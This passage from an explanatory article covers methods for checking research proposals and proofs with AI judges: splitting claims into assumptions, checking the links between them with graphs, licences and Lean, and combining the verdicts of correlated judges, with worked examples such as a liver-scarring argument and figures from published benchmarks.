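| DNA-repair genes predict p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts the genes that radiation turns down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts the genes that radiation turns up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| 12 genes rank patients by time to recurrence | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
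| 12 genes separate patients by size of risk | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Concordance is the chance that the score correctly predicts which of two patients will relapse first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The hazard ratio means that a score one unit higher was associated with 2.46 times the risk of relapse at any given time.

The auditors counted CDO1 as a well-supported discovery and the DNA-repair hypothesis as false. They called the 12-gene result plausible but uncertain, although they also listed it among the failures. The second hypothesis is a good argument for judging assumptions separately, because Kosmos had proposed OGT and CDO1 together, and a single verdict on the pair would have been wrong about one of them.

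The last row shows why a null model is useful. More than a third of random 12-gene sets had a hazard ratio at least as large as the score's, probably because many genes track how fast a tumour is growing. A standard significance test alone would have convinced most readers, because it gave the ratio a p-value of 0.007, which means that a result at least this strong would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the score had no connection with relapse. The hazard ratio is slightly awkward for this comparison, since a score that barely varies between patients can have a large ratio per unit. The concordance result, which doesn't depend on units, was more favourable to Kosmos.

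The verdict on CDO1 may be too generous. Kosmos had already analysed the same data when it proposed the gene, and 39 of 10,000 random genes (0.39 per cent) did as well. A system that searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation would probably find one this good by luck. Kosmos also drew on the literature, which makes luck less likely, but only a new set of cell lines could rule it out. The auditors acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets and that independent data would be better.

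They were too harsh in writing that their analysis refuted the DNA-repair hypothesis. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of those, or 75 per cent, give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. That is almost exactly the share the random genes produced. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 orders, or 8 per cent of the time, so it would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. The test had too little data to refute the hypothesis, and could hardly have supported it either.

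### What to say when there is no evidence

Mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence against a claim is common. Maier reports that 68 per cent of 552 abstracts with null results in the 936-agent study treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. A judge in deep verification can make the same mistake whenever a search finds nothing about an assumption.

A search that finds no evidence for an assumption counts against it only if someone has studied the question. Suppose a judge starts by giving the assumption a 50 per cent chance of being true. If nobody has studied the question, the search would find nothing either way, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Now suppose that many laboratories have studied it. If the effect were real, there was an 80 per cent chance that at least one would have published it, and if it were not, none would have. The probability then falls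 to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17 per cent.

The opposite mistake is to accept an assumption because it's plausible. A plausible statement fits what people already know. To verify it, someone has to observe something that would probably have come out differently if the statement were false. The DNA-repair hypothesis was plausible because cells need to detect damage before p53 can respond, and Kosmos probably used that biology to explain the link. The explanation would have been equally convincing whether the correlation had been positive, negative or absent.

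When the evidence is missing, the judge should therefore call the assumption unverified and report where it searched, whether anyone is likely to have studied the question, and what observation would settle it. For the ALS proposal, the judge could report that the effect of stress on Nup98 and Nup62 is unverified and that the proposal's own experiment would settle it. This verdict would be more useful than "plausible" because it tells the reader what to do next.

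A new hypothesis almost always contains at least one unverified assumption, and testing it is often the reason for doing the experiment, so an unverified assumption isn't necessarily a fault. A checker that treated every unverified assumption as false would reject many of the proposals most worth testing, but if it treated them all as true, it would approve almost anything well written.

### Does splitting improve verdicts?

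Researchers have tested this mainly on news and political claims, with mixed results. Most report F1, a score that combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of real cases that a checker finds, which for errors is the detection rate. Precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Macro-F1, used in the earlier comparison of splitting methods, is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

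*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. The researchers split 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during news events into 1,169 pieces. Human annotators marked each piece true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then judged whether each whole rumour was true, with different kinds of help.

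| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Pieces with all the evidence, no verdicts | 0.581 |
| Pieces with their own evidence, no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Pieces with all the evidence, human verdicts | 0.587 |
| Pieces with their own evidence, human verdicts | 0.627 |
| Pieces with all the evidence, Qwen's verdicts | 0.434 |
| Pieces with their own evidence, Qwen's verdicts | 0.596 |

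Splitting the claim clearly raised the score, by about 0.06, only when each piece came with its own evidence and a human verdict. That gain is an upper limit, because people had already done the hardest part. When Qwen supplied the verdicts and each piece had its own evidence, the score was higher than for the whole claim, but it varied too much between runs to count as a definite improvement. When Qwen supplied the verdicts and the full evidence was repeated for every piece, the score was much lower than without splitting.

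Qwen3-14B's verdicts on the pieces were often wrong. It found 31 per cent of the false pieces, and only 28 per cent of the pieces it called false were false, so its F1 for detecting false pieces was 0.29. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to find false assumptions, though the best models of late 2026 are far larger and would probably do better.

Akhter and colleagues also tried two datasets that had no separate evidence or human verdicts for the pieces of each claim. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and gives several sources for each claim, splitting claims reduced macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, where each claim has one source, the small drop could have been due to chance.

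They argue that a judge does less damage by answering "unverified" than by guessing. A second model, trained on this kind of data, was worse than Qwen at judging pieces but answered "unverified" for 35 per cent of them, against Qwen's 16 per cent. When each piece had separate evidence, the second model's verdicts led to nearly the same score on whole claims as Qwen's, 0.584 against 0.596. This support is weak because the second model's results varied widely between runs. The model also found only 4 per cent of the false pieces, so a judge this cautious would miss nearly every false assumption.

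An irrelevant piece can also do harm. Chungkham and colleagues had Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, check claims about numbers and dates, with or without first splitting them into yes-or-no questions. The model made ten attempts at each claim. When a second, trained model chose the best attempt, the questions reduced macro-F1 from 0.532 to 0.518. When the final answer was simply the most common one, the questions made almost no difference (0.462 without them, 0.464 with them). The researchers found that some questions drew the model towards side issues. They also suggest that ten attempts already covered the different aspects of a claim, leaving little for the questions to add.

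MiniCheck, which introduced a fact-checking model in 2024, had already found that splitting made almost no difference. Akhter and colleagues cite its conclusion that language models don't need splitting to check facts well.

Tran and colleagues report much better results. Splitting improved accuracy on all five datasets, from a gain of 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where most claims already contain a single fact, to 25.8 points on SciFact, where accuracy rose from 54.1 to 79.9 per cent. The SciFact gain is the most relevant to research proposals, but it's larger than their explanation can account for. They report that 12 per cent of the SciFact claims use a conjunction to join two or more assertions. Correcting every one of those would have raised accuracy by only 12 points.

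Some of the rest may come from claims that combine facts in other ways, as the APOE4 claims do. But Tran and colleagues also describe a rule that rejects a whole claim if any piece is false. Because 124 of the 188 SciFact claims are false, a checker that rejected every claim would score 66 per cent, more than the checker scored without splitting. Splitting could therefore have raised the score by making the checker reject more claims, even if its judgement didn't improve.

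We don't yet know how much hiding the rest of the text helps. Akhter and colleagues gave the model the whole claim alongside the pieces for its final verdict. Tran and colleagues had the checker score each piece separately, but they also changed how it reached a final verdict. A clean test would give a judge the same statements and evidence twice, once with the surrounding argument and once without.

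Splitting a proposal into assumptions helps when each assumption matters to the claim, has evidence that bears on it specifically, and gets a reliable verdict. Otherwise, splitting gives the model more text to misread and more wrong verdicts to build on, which would explain why the results on splitting differ. A deep verification system should therefore run a separate search for each assumption instead of using the same papers for all of them. Even then, the system will do best on assumptions that the proposal shares with earlier work, such as whether a certain cell type carries R, and worst on the new causal step.

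## Checking the links between assumptions

Even if every assumption in a proposal is true, a bad link between assumptions can leave the core claim unsupported. Checking each assumption separately won't reveal the bad link.

Suppose researchers have confirmed three assumptions of the liver proposal: a tolerable dose blocks R, the scar-forming cells carry R, and blocking R cuts the liver's collagen production by 30 per cent. The proposal's conclusion that the drug slows scarring could still be false, because a scar grows by the difference between the collagen the liver makes and the collagen it breaks down. Say an untreated liver makes 10 units of collagen a week and breaks down 6, so the scar grows by 4. The drug lowers production to 7. If blocking R also lowers breakdown to 3, the scar still grows by 4 units a week.

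A judge who checked the three assumptions would have rightly approved all of them. But the conclusion also requires a fourth assumption, that breakdown falls by less than production does, which the proposal never states. Bad links in research arguments often result from unstated premises like this one.

To check a link, the judge supposes that the premises are true and asks whether the conclusion could still be false. The judge has to see the premises, so the isolation is less strict than before, but doesn't need the rest of the proposal. A checker can test links this way even when the proposal's main assumptions are still unverified.

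### Arguments as graphs

The checker first has to work out which premises each link uses, and usually records them in a directed acyclic graph. In this diagram, each statement is a point, and arrows run to it from the statements it depends on. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to its start, so the diagram can't represent a circular argument.

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues built such graphs from AI-written solutions to maths problems. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. A language model lists the premises of each step in turn, which are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A missing premise does more harm than an extra one because it makes a sound step look unsupported. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama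 3.1 found at least 96 per cent of the premises in each of the four sets of problems.

The model then checks the step alone for a mathematical error, and checks it against its premises for a logical error. A program then follows the arrows to find steps that are sound in themselves but rest on a wrong one. If a solution miscounts 15 boxes as 12 and then multiplies 12 by 4, the multiplication is right but the total is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call such a step an accumulation error. The table gives Llama's accuracy on each kind of step in school maths solutions that reached a wrong answer.

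| Kind of step | Model sees everything so far (%) | Model sees only the premises (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Wrong in itself | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| Inherits an earlier error | 12.0 | 57.5 |

The large gain on inherited errors is partly automatic, because once the model has found the original mistake, the program can mark everything that depends on it without further judgement. The gain on steps that are wrong in themselves is better evidence that a narrow view helps. However, the false-alarm rate on correct steps also rose, from about 3 to 11 per cent. The reference labels are also imperfect. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote them, and when two of the researchers checked 71, they disagreed with 5 of the error labels.

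Separating inherited errors from original ones helps with repairing a proposal, because correcting one statement may fix several others. But PARC draws premises only from the steps the author wrote down. Its graph of the liver argument would have an arrow from "the liver makes less collagen" to "scarring slows", and the judge would still have to think of collagen breakdown, which the author left out.

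*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also arranges the argument as a graph, and checks each statement after its premises. A statement passes only if all its premises have passed and the step from them is sound. The check stops at the first failure. That suits a proof, which a single error invalidates, but a proposal's author would also want to know whether the other links hold.

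Their simplest test shows how much separate checks can matter. It starts with a row of four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make a shorter row, and repeats this until one number is left. In about half the cases, a program changed one digit in one of the sums. With eight starting numbers, which require 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it read all the additions at once and 98.1 when it checked each one separately. The score is an F1 that combines the share of correct calculations the model accepted with the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error. The prompt for the single reading also included an instruction to examine each equation, and the model's output looked as though it had done so.

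Ordinary prose is harder to cut up this cleanly. For written solutions, Fang and colleagues therefore checked whole paragraphs, and gave the model all the earlier paragraphs that had passed instead of a minimal set of premises. They used ProcessBench, a collection of AI-written maths solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Method | School problems | Harder problems (MATH) | Olympiad problems |
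|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 59.8 | 49.4 | 35.9 |
| PARC | 70.0 | 66.5 | not tested |
| Graph of Verification | 78.1 | 72.7 | 65.2 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that extracting minimal premises from prose is too fragile. They may be right, but their method differs from PARC in both the size of the pieces and the amount of context, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two mattered. Their method also accepted 80 per cent of the correct solutions to the Olympiad problems, while a single reading accepted 90 per cent.

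For a research proposal, it is probably safer to give the judge a few premises too many than too few. But giving it the author's whole case would bring back the persuasion that isolation removes.

### Theoria: every change needs a licence

A graph of the written steps leaves out unstated premises. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, designed a format that makes such premises easier to see. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what has been established so far and what remains to be found.

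Take the problem of finding every number x for which x² = 3x, and a solver that answers 3. The rewritten solution might look like this:

| State | Contents | Licence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ANSWER = ?; x² = 3x | None, because this is the starting point |
| 1 | ANSWER = ?; x = 3 | Computation: divide both sides by x |
| 2 | ANSWER = 3 | Computation: copy the value of x |

Every change between two states must be justified by a citation of a known result, a computation that someone can repeat, or "problem given", which refers to something the problem states. The justification must cover the whole change. Dividing by x is valid only if x isn't zero, and state 0 doesn't include that condition, so the change to state 1 isn't justified. The author can't add "x is not zero" as a separate step either, because nothing in the problem supports it. The solution therefore fails the check,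 which is the right result because zero is also an answer.

One model proposes the answer and another rewrites it as states. Separate judges then check the citations, the computations and the facts taken from the problem. Another judge checks state 0, because an unjustified premise could otherwise enter there without a licence. A filter discards any objection whose points are all trivial. The system can also answer an objection by adding one standard convention of the field as an explicit premise, provided that the convention has a published source and fully resolves the objection. After a limited number of repairs, the system either certifies the answer or declines to.

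In the liver argument, the step from "collagen production falls" to "scarring slows" would need a licence. A citation showing that scars consist of collagen wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't account for collagen breakdown. In Theoria, the judge compares the licence with the step, which is a narrower task than reading a whole proposal for gaps. The judge still has to know or work out that scars also lose collagen.

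Saldivar and Slivinski tested the format on 95 proofs and arguments from 15 fields, each with one machine-inserted error. GPT-5.5 with web search judged them in both conditions.

| Planted error | Number | Theoria caught | Holistic judging caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Invented citation | 20 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 100% | 100% |
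| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| All | 95 | 94.7% | 83.2% |

Theoria caught 12 errors that holistic judging missed, and missed one that holistic judging caught. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 1 per cent of the time. The advantage appeared in hidden premises and invented citations, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. The lack of any difference on arithmetic is weaker support for their theory, because holistic judging caught 19 of the 20 arithmetic errors, which left almost no room for improvement.

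Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. Mukherjee and colleagues tested both kinds, and on school problems Llama's accuracy was 86 per cent for solutions with planted errors and 75 per cent for those with natural errors. A detection rate of 94.7 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic for real proposals, though the comparison between the two methods is fair.

The second test used 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4 per cent. It declined to certify the other 80, although the solver's original answer was right for 58 of them. Holistic judges were about as precise. Among the 105 answers each judge rated highest, precision was 92.4 per cent for Claude Opus and 93.3 per cent for a GPT-based judge. Without a fixed number to certify, Claude Opus accepted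 148 answers, 43 more than Theoria, with a precision of 90.5 per cent.

The methods mostly failed on different problems. Theoria and Claude Opus together let through wrong answers to 14 problems, and only 2 of those got past both. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to the different formats. But the two holistic judges, which share a format, differed from each other as much as Theoria differed from the GPT-based judge. Each pair shared 4 of 11 failures. A second opinion is worth having, but this test doesn't show that it has to come from a structured method.

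Some errors never appear as a change between states. If the rewriting model reads "at most" as "at least" in the problem, every later step may still be licensed. A word can also shift its meaning gradually over several steps. Some scientific reasoning doesn't fit the format. On graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified all 7 in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest that experimental science would need extra licences for measurements, statistical inferences and modelling assumptions, all of which a research proposal would use constantly.

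### Expanding a step to see whether it holds

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, looks for the same gaps in a different way. The checker tries to write a step out in finer detail, keeping the original reasoning and conclusion, instead of judging directly whether the step is wrong. If it can't fill in the detail, it treats the step as suspect.

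The expanded version has to show where each fact it uses comes from. In the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, one step goes from a² being even to a being even. That step uses two facts from earlier in the proof, that a² is even and that a is a whole number, and one from outside it, that any whole number with an even square is even. Outside facts need a proof or a precise source, but routine algebra doesn't.

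Each step starts as open. The checker marks a step as verified after expanding it and supporting every outside fact, and as flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. It checks each supposed flaw a second time to guard against quibbles. The checker rejects the whole proof if it confirms a flaw, or if it makes no progress for five rounds in a row.

The sorting matters because a false claim can sound like a textbook rule. One test proof includes the claim that a certain number describing a space always doubles when another space covers it exactly twice. This isn't true in general for the infinite spaces in the proof, but all the simpler checkers accepted it. The expanded version lists the rule as a separate outside fact that needs a source.

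Sun used 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Step-level elaboration | 8 | 10 |

The elaborate check rejected all ten invalid proofs, which is a good result, but it and the plain sentence-by-sentence check each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The elaborate check caught one more invalid proof and rejected one more valid one. Sun writes in the abstract that the experiment "demonstrates" that the added constraints are indispensable. The abstract of the later conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, uses "suggests", which is still generous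 for a difference of one proof each way. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply told to find flaws or gaps, and suspects that the published problems were in its training data.

The three valid proofs that Sun's checker rejected all relied on unstated conventions. One assumed that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists would take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it, so the checker rejected the proof. It accepted the proof when Sun supplied the convention and a reference solution. The other two proofs needed the entries on a matrix's diagonal to be greater than zero, but the stated condition also allowed zero.

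These are false alarms by the experts' standard, but they would be useful comments on a proposal. A reader from a neighbouring field might well be confused by the same unstated assumption, and adding a sentence would fix it. False alarms do harm when the checker rejects a proposal because a convention is unstated. Theoria instead adds the convention as a visible premise, which is better because a specialist can then confirm it.

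### How well models judge single steps

All these methods end with a model deciding whether one step is sound. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) measured how well models do this on difficult mathematics. It used 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof rather than just a number. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. The 780 include steps that lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

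The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. Their main score, balanced F1, combines the share of correct items a verifier accepts with the share of wrong items it catches. To get credit for finding the first error, a verifier has to name the exact step. Random guessing would score 50 on single steps.

| Verifier | Single steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
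| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Models from 2025 are well behind the best of late 2026, so knowing how they failed will stay useful for longer than knowing their scores. Weak verifiers approved nearly everything. Judging by their published scores, Llama accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps and caught about 10 per cent of the wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97 per cent of the correct steps and caught about 44 per cent of the wrong ones.

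Pandit and colleagues looked closely at one open model, Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it tended to accept steps with too little support. In one solution, Gemini had shown that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude had divided a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps. Proposals contain the same kinds of mistakes, such as generalizing from a result in one cell line to a disease.

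Asking for a verdict on every step helped the strongest models find the first error. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. Several weaker models got worse, including Seed-OSS-36B, whose score fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A system that checks links one by one therefore needs a model that is already good at checking them. Letting a model reason for longer also improved its verdicts on steps, but taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B barely helped.

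### What a formal proof checker settles

A formal checker such as Lean can verify the link without a judge, but a reader still has to decide whether the code matches what the author meant and approve the starting assumptions.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem using the basic theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges.) One plausible translation into Lean omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the theorem false. Another is trivially true because it lets each point serve as its own maximum. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial version, but the proof would establish nothing about maxima. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, 19 per cent of a leading AI system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

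People make these mistakes too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose maintainers have corrected 291 that didn't express the intended problem. At least 83 per cent of the errors arose in translation, when the original wording was clear. The others came from details that the original left out or got wrong. The maintainers look for errors by having specialists review each statement, proving simple cases with known answers, and running automated provers on the collection. A surprisingly easy proof or disproof often means that the statement doesn't express the intended problem. A proposal's checker could use the same test, since an assumption that turns out to be trivially true probably lost its content when it was rewritten.

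It also helps if someone else wrote the statement before the proof was attempted. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Its Lean proof used the version of the problem already in this collection, so nobody could suspect OpenAI of choosing a convenient wording.

Even when a Lean proof establishes the right statement, it doesn't show that the written argument beside it is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced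 a valid proof, so checking the Lean proof would not have revealed the error in the original.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's fluid-flow proof. One lemma in the written paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. The theorem is proved either way, and they don't allege that the written lemma is false. But a mathematician who wants to reuse that lemma can't rely on the Lean result, because it proves a weaker one.

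The remedy is to check single links in Lean. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an author argues from a to b and then from b to c, a direct proof that a implies c supports neither step. Its system breaks the written proof into small steps, picks out the suspicious ones and translates each into Lean separately. A language model then scores how well the translation preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning, each from 0 to 1. The final score is the square root of the product of the first two scores, multiplied by the third, so a translation with perfect premises but a conclusion score of 0.5 can get at most 0.71. The Lean result counts as evidence only if the translation is faithful enough.

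With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve gave the right verdict on 81.4 per cent of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3 per cent when the same model was asked directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5 and 75.0 per cent. For a flawed proof, the right verdict had to name the first wrong step. The improvement is worthwhile, but a language model still decides whether each translation into Lean is faithful, so the verdict can be wrong even when Lean's check is correct.

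Lean could help with the liver argument if someone wrote it as a statement about quantities. Lean would not accept a proof that the scar grows more slowly based on lower production alone, so the author would have to add the premise about breakdown. A liver specialist would then have to say whether a smaller weekly gain in collagen is what doctors mean by slower scarring, or whether they care more about how stiff the liver is and how well it works.

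## Combining many verdicts into one

After the judges have assessed the assumptions and links, the checker has to combine their verdicts into one answer about whether to trust the proposal. The same verdicts can support very different answers, depending on how the assumptions relate to one another and how often the judges are wrong. The calculations below treat every assumption as necessary to the core claim, although in practice some matter much more than others.

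### The probability that every assumption is true

The probability that two assumptions are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first is true. Each further assumption multiplies the result by its probability given that all the earlier ones are true. If the assumptions are independent, their individual probabilities can simply be multiplied, so the probability that ten assumptions at 95 per cent each are all true is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent.

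Assumptions in one proposal are rarely independent. Suppose ten assumptions about liver cells are each 95 per cent likely to be true, and all rely on one antibody, the reagent that researchers used to detect R. All ten are true if the antibody works and false if it sticks to the wrong protein, so the chance that all ten are true is also 95 per cent. At the other extreme, no two assumptions ever fail together. Each then fails in a different 5 per cent of cases, so one of them fails in 50 per cent of cases and all ten hold in the rest.

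In general, the probability that all the assumptions hold is at most the probability of the least likely one. It is at least 1 minus the sum of their separate chances of failure, or zero if that sum is more than 1.

| Assumptions at 95% each | Failures never coincide | Independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

Checking each assumption in isolation can't show where in this range a proposal falls. A judge who sees only one assumption can estimate how likely it is, but not how likely it would be if the others were true. Ten such judges would each report 95 per cent whether the assumptions all relied on the same antibody or never failed together.

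In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the same difficulty in debates, where two debaters defend opposite answers in front of a judge. An honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each claim a probability of 50 per cent hides this, because the figures would be the same if A and B were unrelated (a 25 per cent chance that both are true) or always true together (a 50 per cent chance). Their solution was to have the debater estimate the probability of B assuming A is true. The debater then gives 50 per cent for A and 0 per cent for B given A, which multiply to the correct probability of zero that both are true.

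A checker could do the same with a proposal by asking each judge to suppose that the earlier assumptions are true, without showing the argument that connects them. Listing what the assumptions share, such as an antibody, a cell line or a dataset, would also help, because assumptions that rely on the same thing are likely to fail together.

### What a flag is worth

The judges also make mistakes. Suppose each proposal has 20 assumptions, and half of all proposals are flawed, with exactly one false assumption each. The judge flags a false assumption 80 per cent of the time and a true one 5 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent.

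A sound proposal escapes without a flag only if the judge gets all 20 assumptions right, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. The other 64 per cent of sound proposals get at least one flag. A flawed proposal escapes if the judge misses the false assumption and raises no false alarm on the other 19, and the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.95 to the power of 19, or 7.5 per cent. Among 10,000 proposals, the results would be:

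| | At least one flag | No flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 flawed proposals | 4,623 | 377 |
| 5,000 sound proposals | 3,208 | 1,792 |

Of the 7,831 flagged proposals, 4,623 are flawed, so a flag raises the chance that a proposal is flawed only from 50 to about 59 per cent. A clean report is more informative, because it lowers the chance from 50 to about 17 per cent. The judge would raise 4,000 correct flags and about 9,750 false ones, so 29 per cent of individual flags would point to a real error.

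With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the judge would flag only 18 per cent of sound proposals. A flag would raise the chance of a flaw to about 82 per cent, but a clean report would still leave a 17 per cent chance. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent and the detection rate rose to 95 per cent, a clean report would lower the chance to 5 per cent, but a flag would raise it to only 60 per cent. Developers therefore need to decide whether they want people to rely on flags or on clean reports.

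Splitting assumptions into smaller pieces gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the checker divides each of the 20 assumptions into three, and this improves detection from 80 to 95 per cent. If the false-alarm rate for each piece stays at 5 per cent, the judge will flag 95 per cent of sound proposals, and a flag will raise the chance of a flaw only from 50 to 51 per cent. To keep the share of flagged sound proposals at 64 per cent, the false-alarm rate for each piece would have to fall to 1.7 per cent. The rate may well fall somewhat, since a small statement is usually easier to judge.

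Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found this trade-off when they used GPT-5-mini to check 1,000 olympiad-level solutions. Their method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as the model reports an error. It caught about 82 per cent of the faulty proofs, up from about 66 per cent with a single reading, but it accepted 85 per cent of the correct ones, down from 92 per cent.

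Some of those apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues examined 20 from GPT-5 and found that nine were critical errors, nine were minor errors and two were baseless objections. For a much weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. The measured false-alarm rate can therefore be much too high for a strong judge, though about right for a weak one.

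False alarms may also cluster. A judge that flags every unstated convention will raise many flags on some proposals and few on others, so at the same average false-alarm rate it will flag less than 64 per cent of sound proposals. This clustering does not make the individual flags more reliable.

### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

*Odds Law* (2026) explains why asking several judges reduces errors when the judges' errors are independent. In the example, a clean report is 4.75 times as likely for a sound proposal as for a flawed one. The odds start at 1 to 1, so one clean report raises them to 4.75 to 1 in favour of a sound proposal, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of a flaw. A second independent clean report multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 23 to 1, and the chance of a flaw falls to 4 per cent. But if the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, its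 report will always match the first one, so the chance stays at 17 per cent.

The next table gives each assumption three judges instead of one.

| Judges per assumption | Chance of a flaw after a flag | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 17% |
| Three independent, any one can flag | 51% | 1% |
| Three independent, two must agree to flag | 87% | 9% |
| Three with identical errors, either rule | 59% | 17% |

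Real judges fall somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose all available models have learned to accept the same 15 per cent of false assumptions, and each judge catches 94 per cent of the rest, for the same overall detection rate of 80 per cent. Adding more judges can't raise detection above 85 per cent. If one judge's flag is enough to flag an assumption and the judges' false alarms are independent, each extra judge will still add false alarms.

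Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close real models come to the bottom row. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, votes.

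When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Rewording the prompt made no real difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on sentence pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, so the ambiguity of some pairs does not seem to explain the result.

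Using models from different developers helped very little, because correlations within a family were only about 0.05 higher than between families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Neither result comes from research proposals, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

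Shared failures can even make a unanimous vote less reliable than a narrow one. In one version of the model in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), nine AI workers vote on each case. In 90 per cent of cases, each worker errs independently 20 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, something misleads them all, and each errs 90 per cent of the time. The majority verdict is then wrong in 21 per cent of 5–4 votes and 24 per cent of 9–0 votes. Nine workers who are each right 80 per cent of the time seldom all agree, so unanimity often means that something has misled them.

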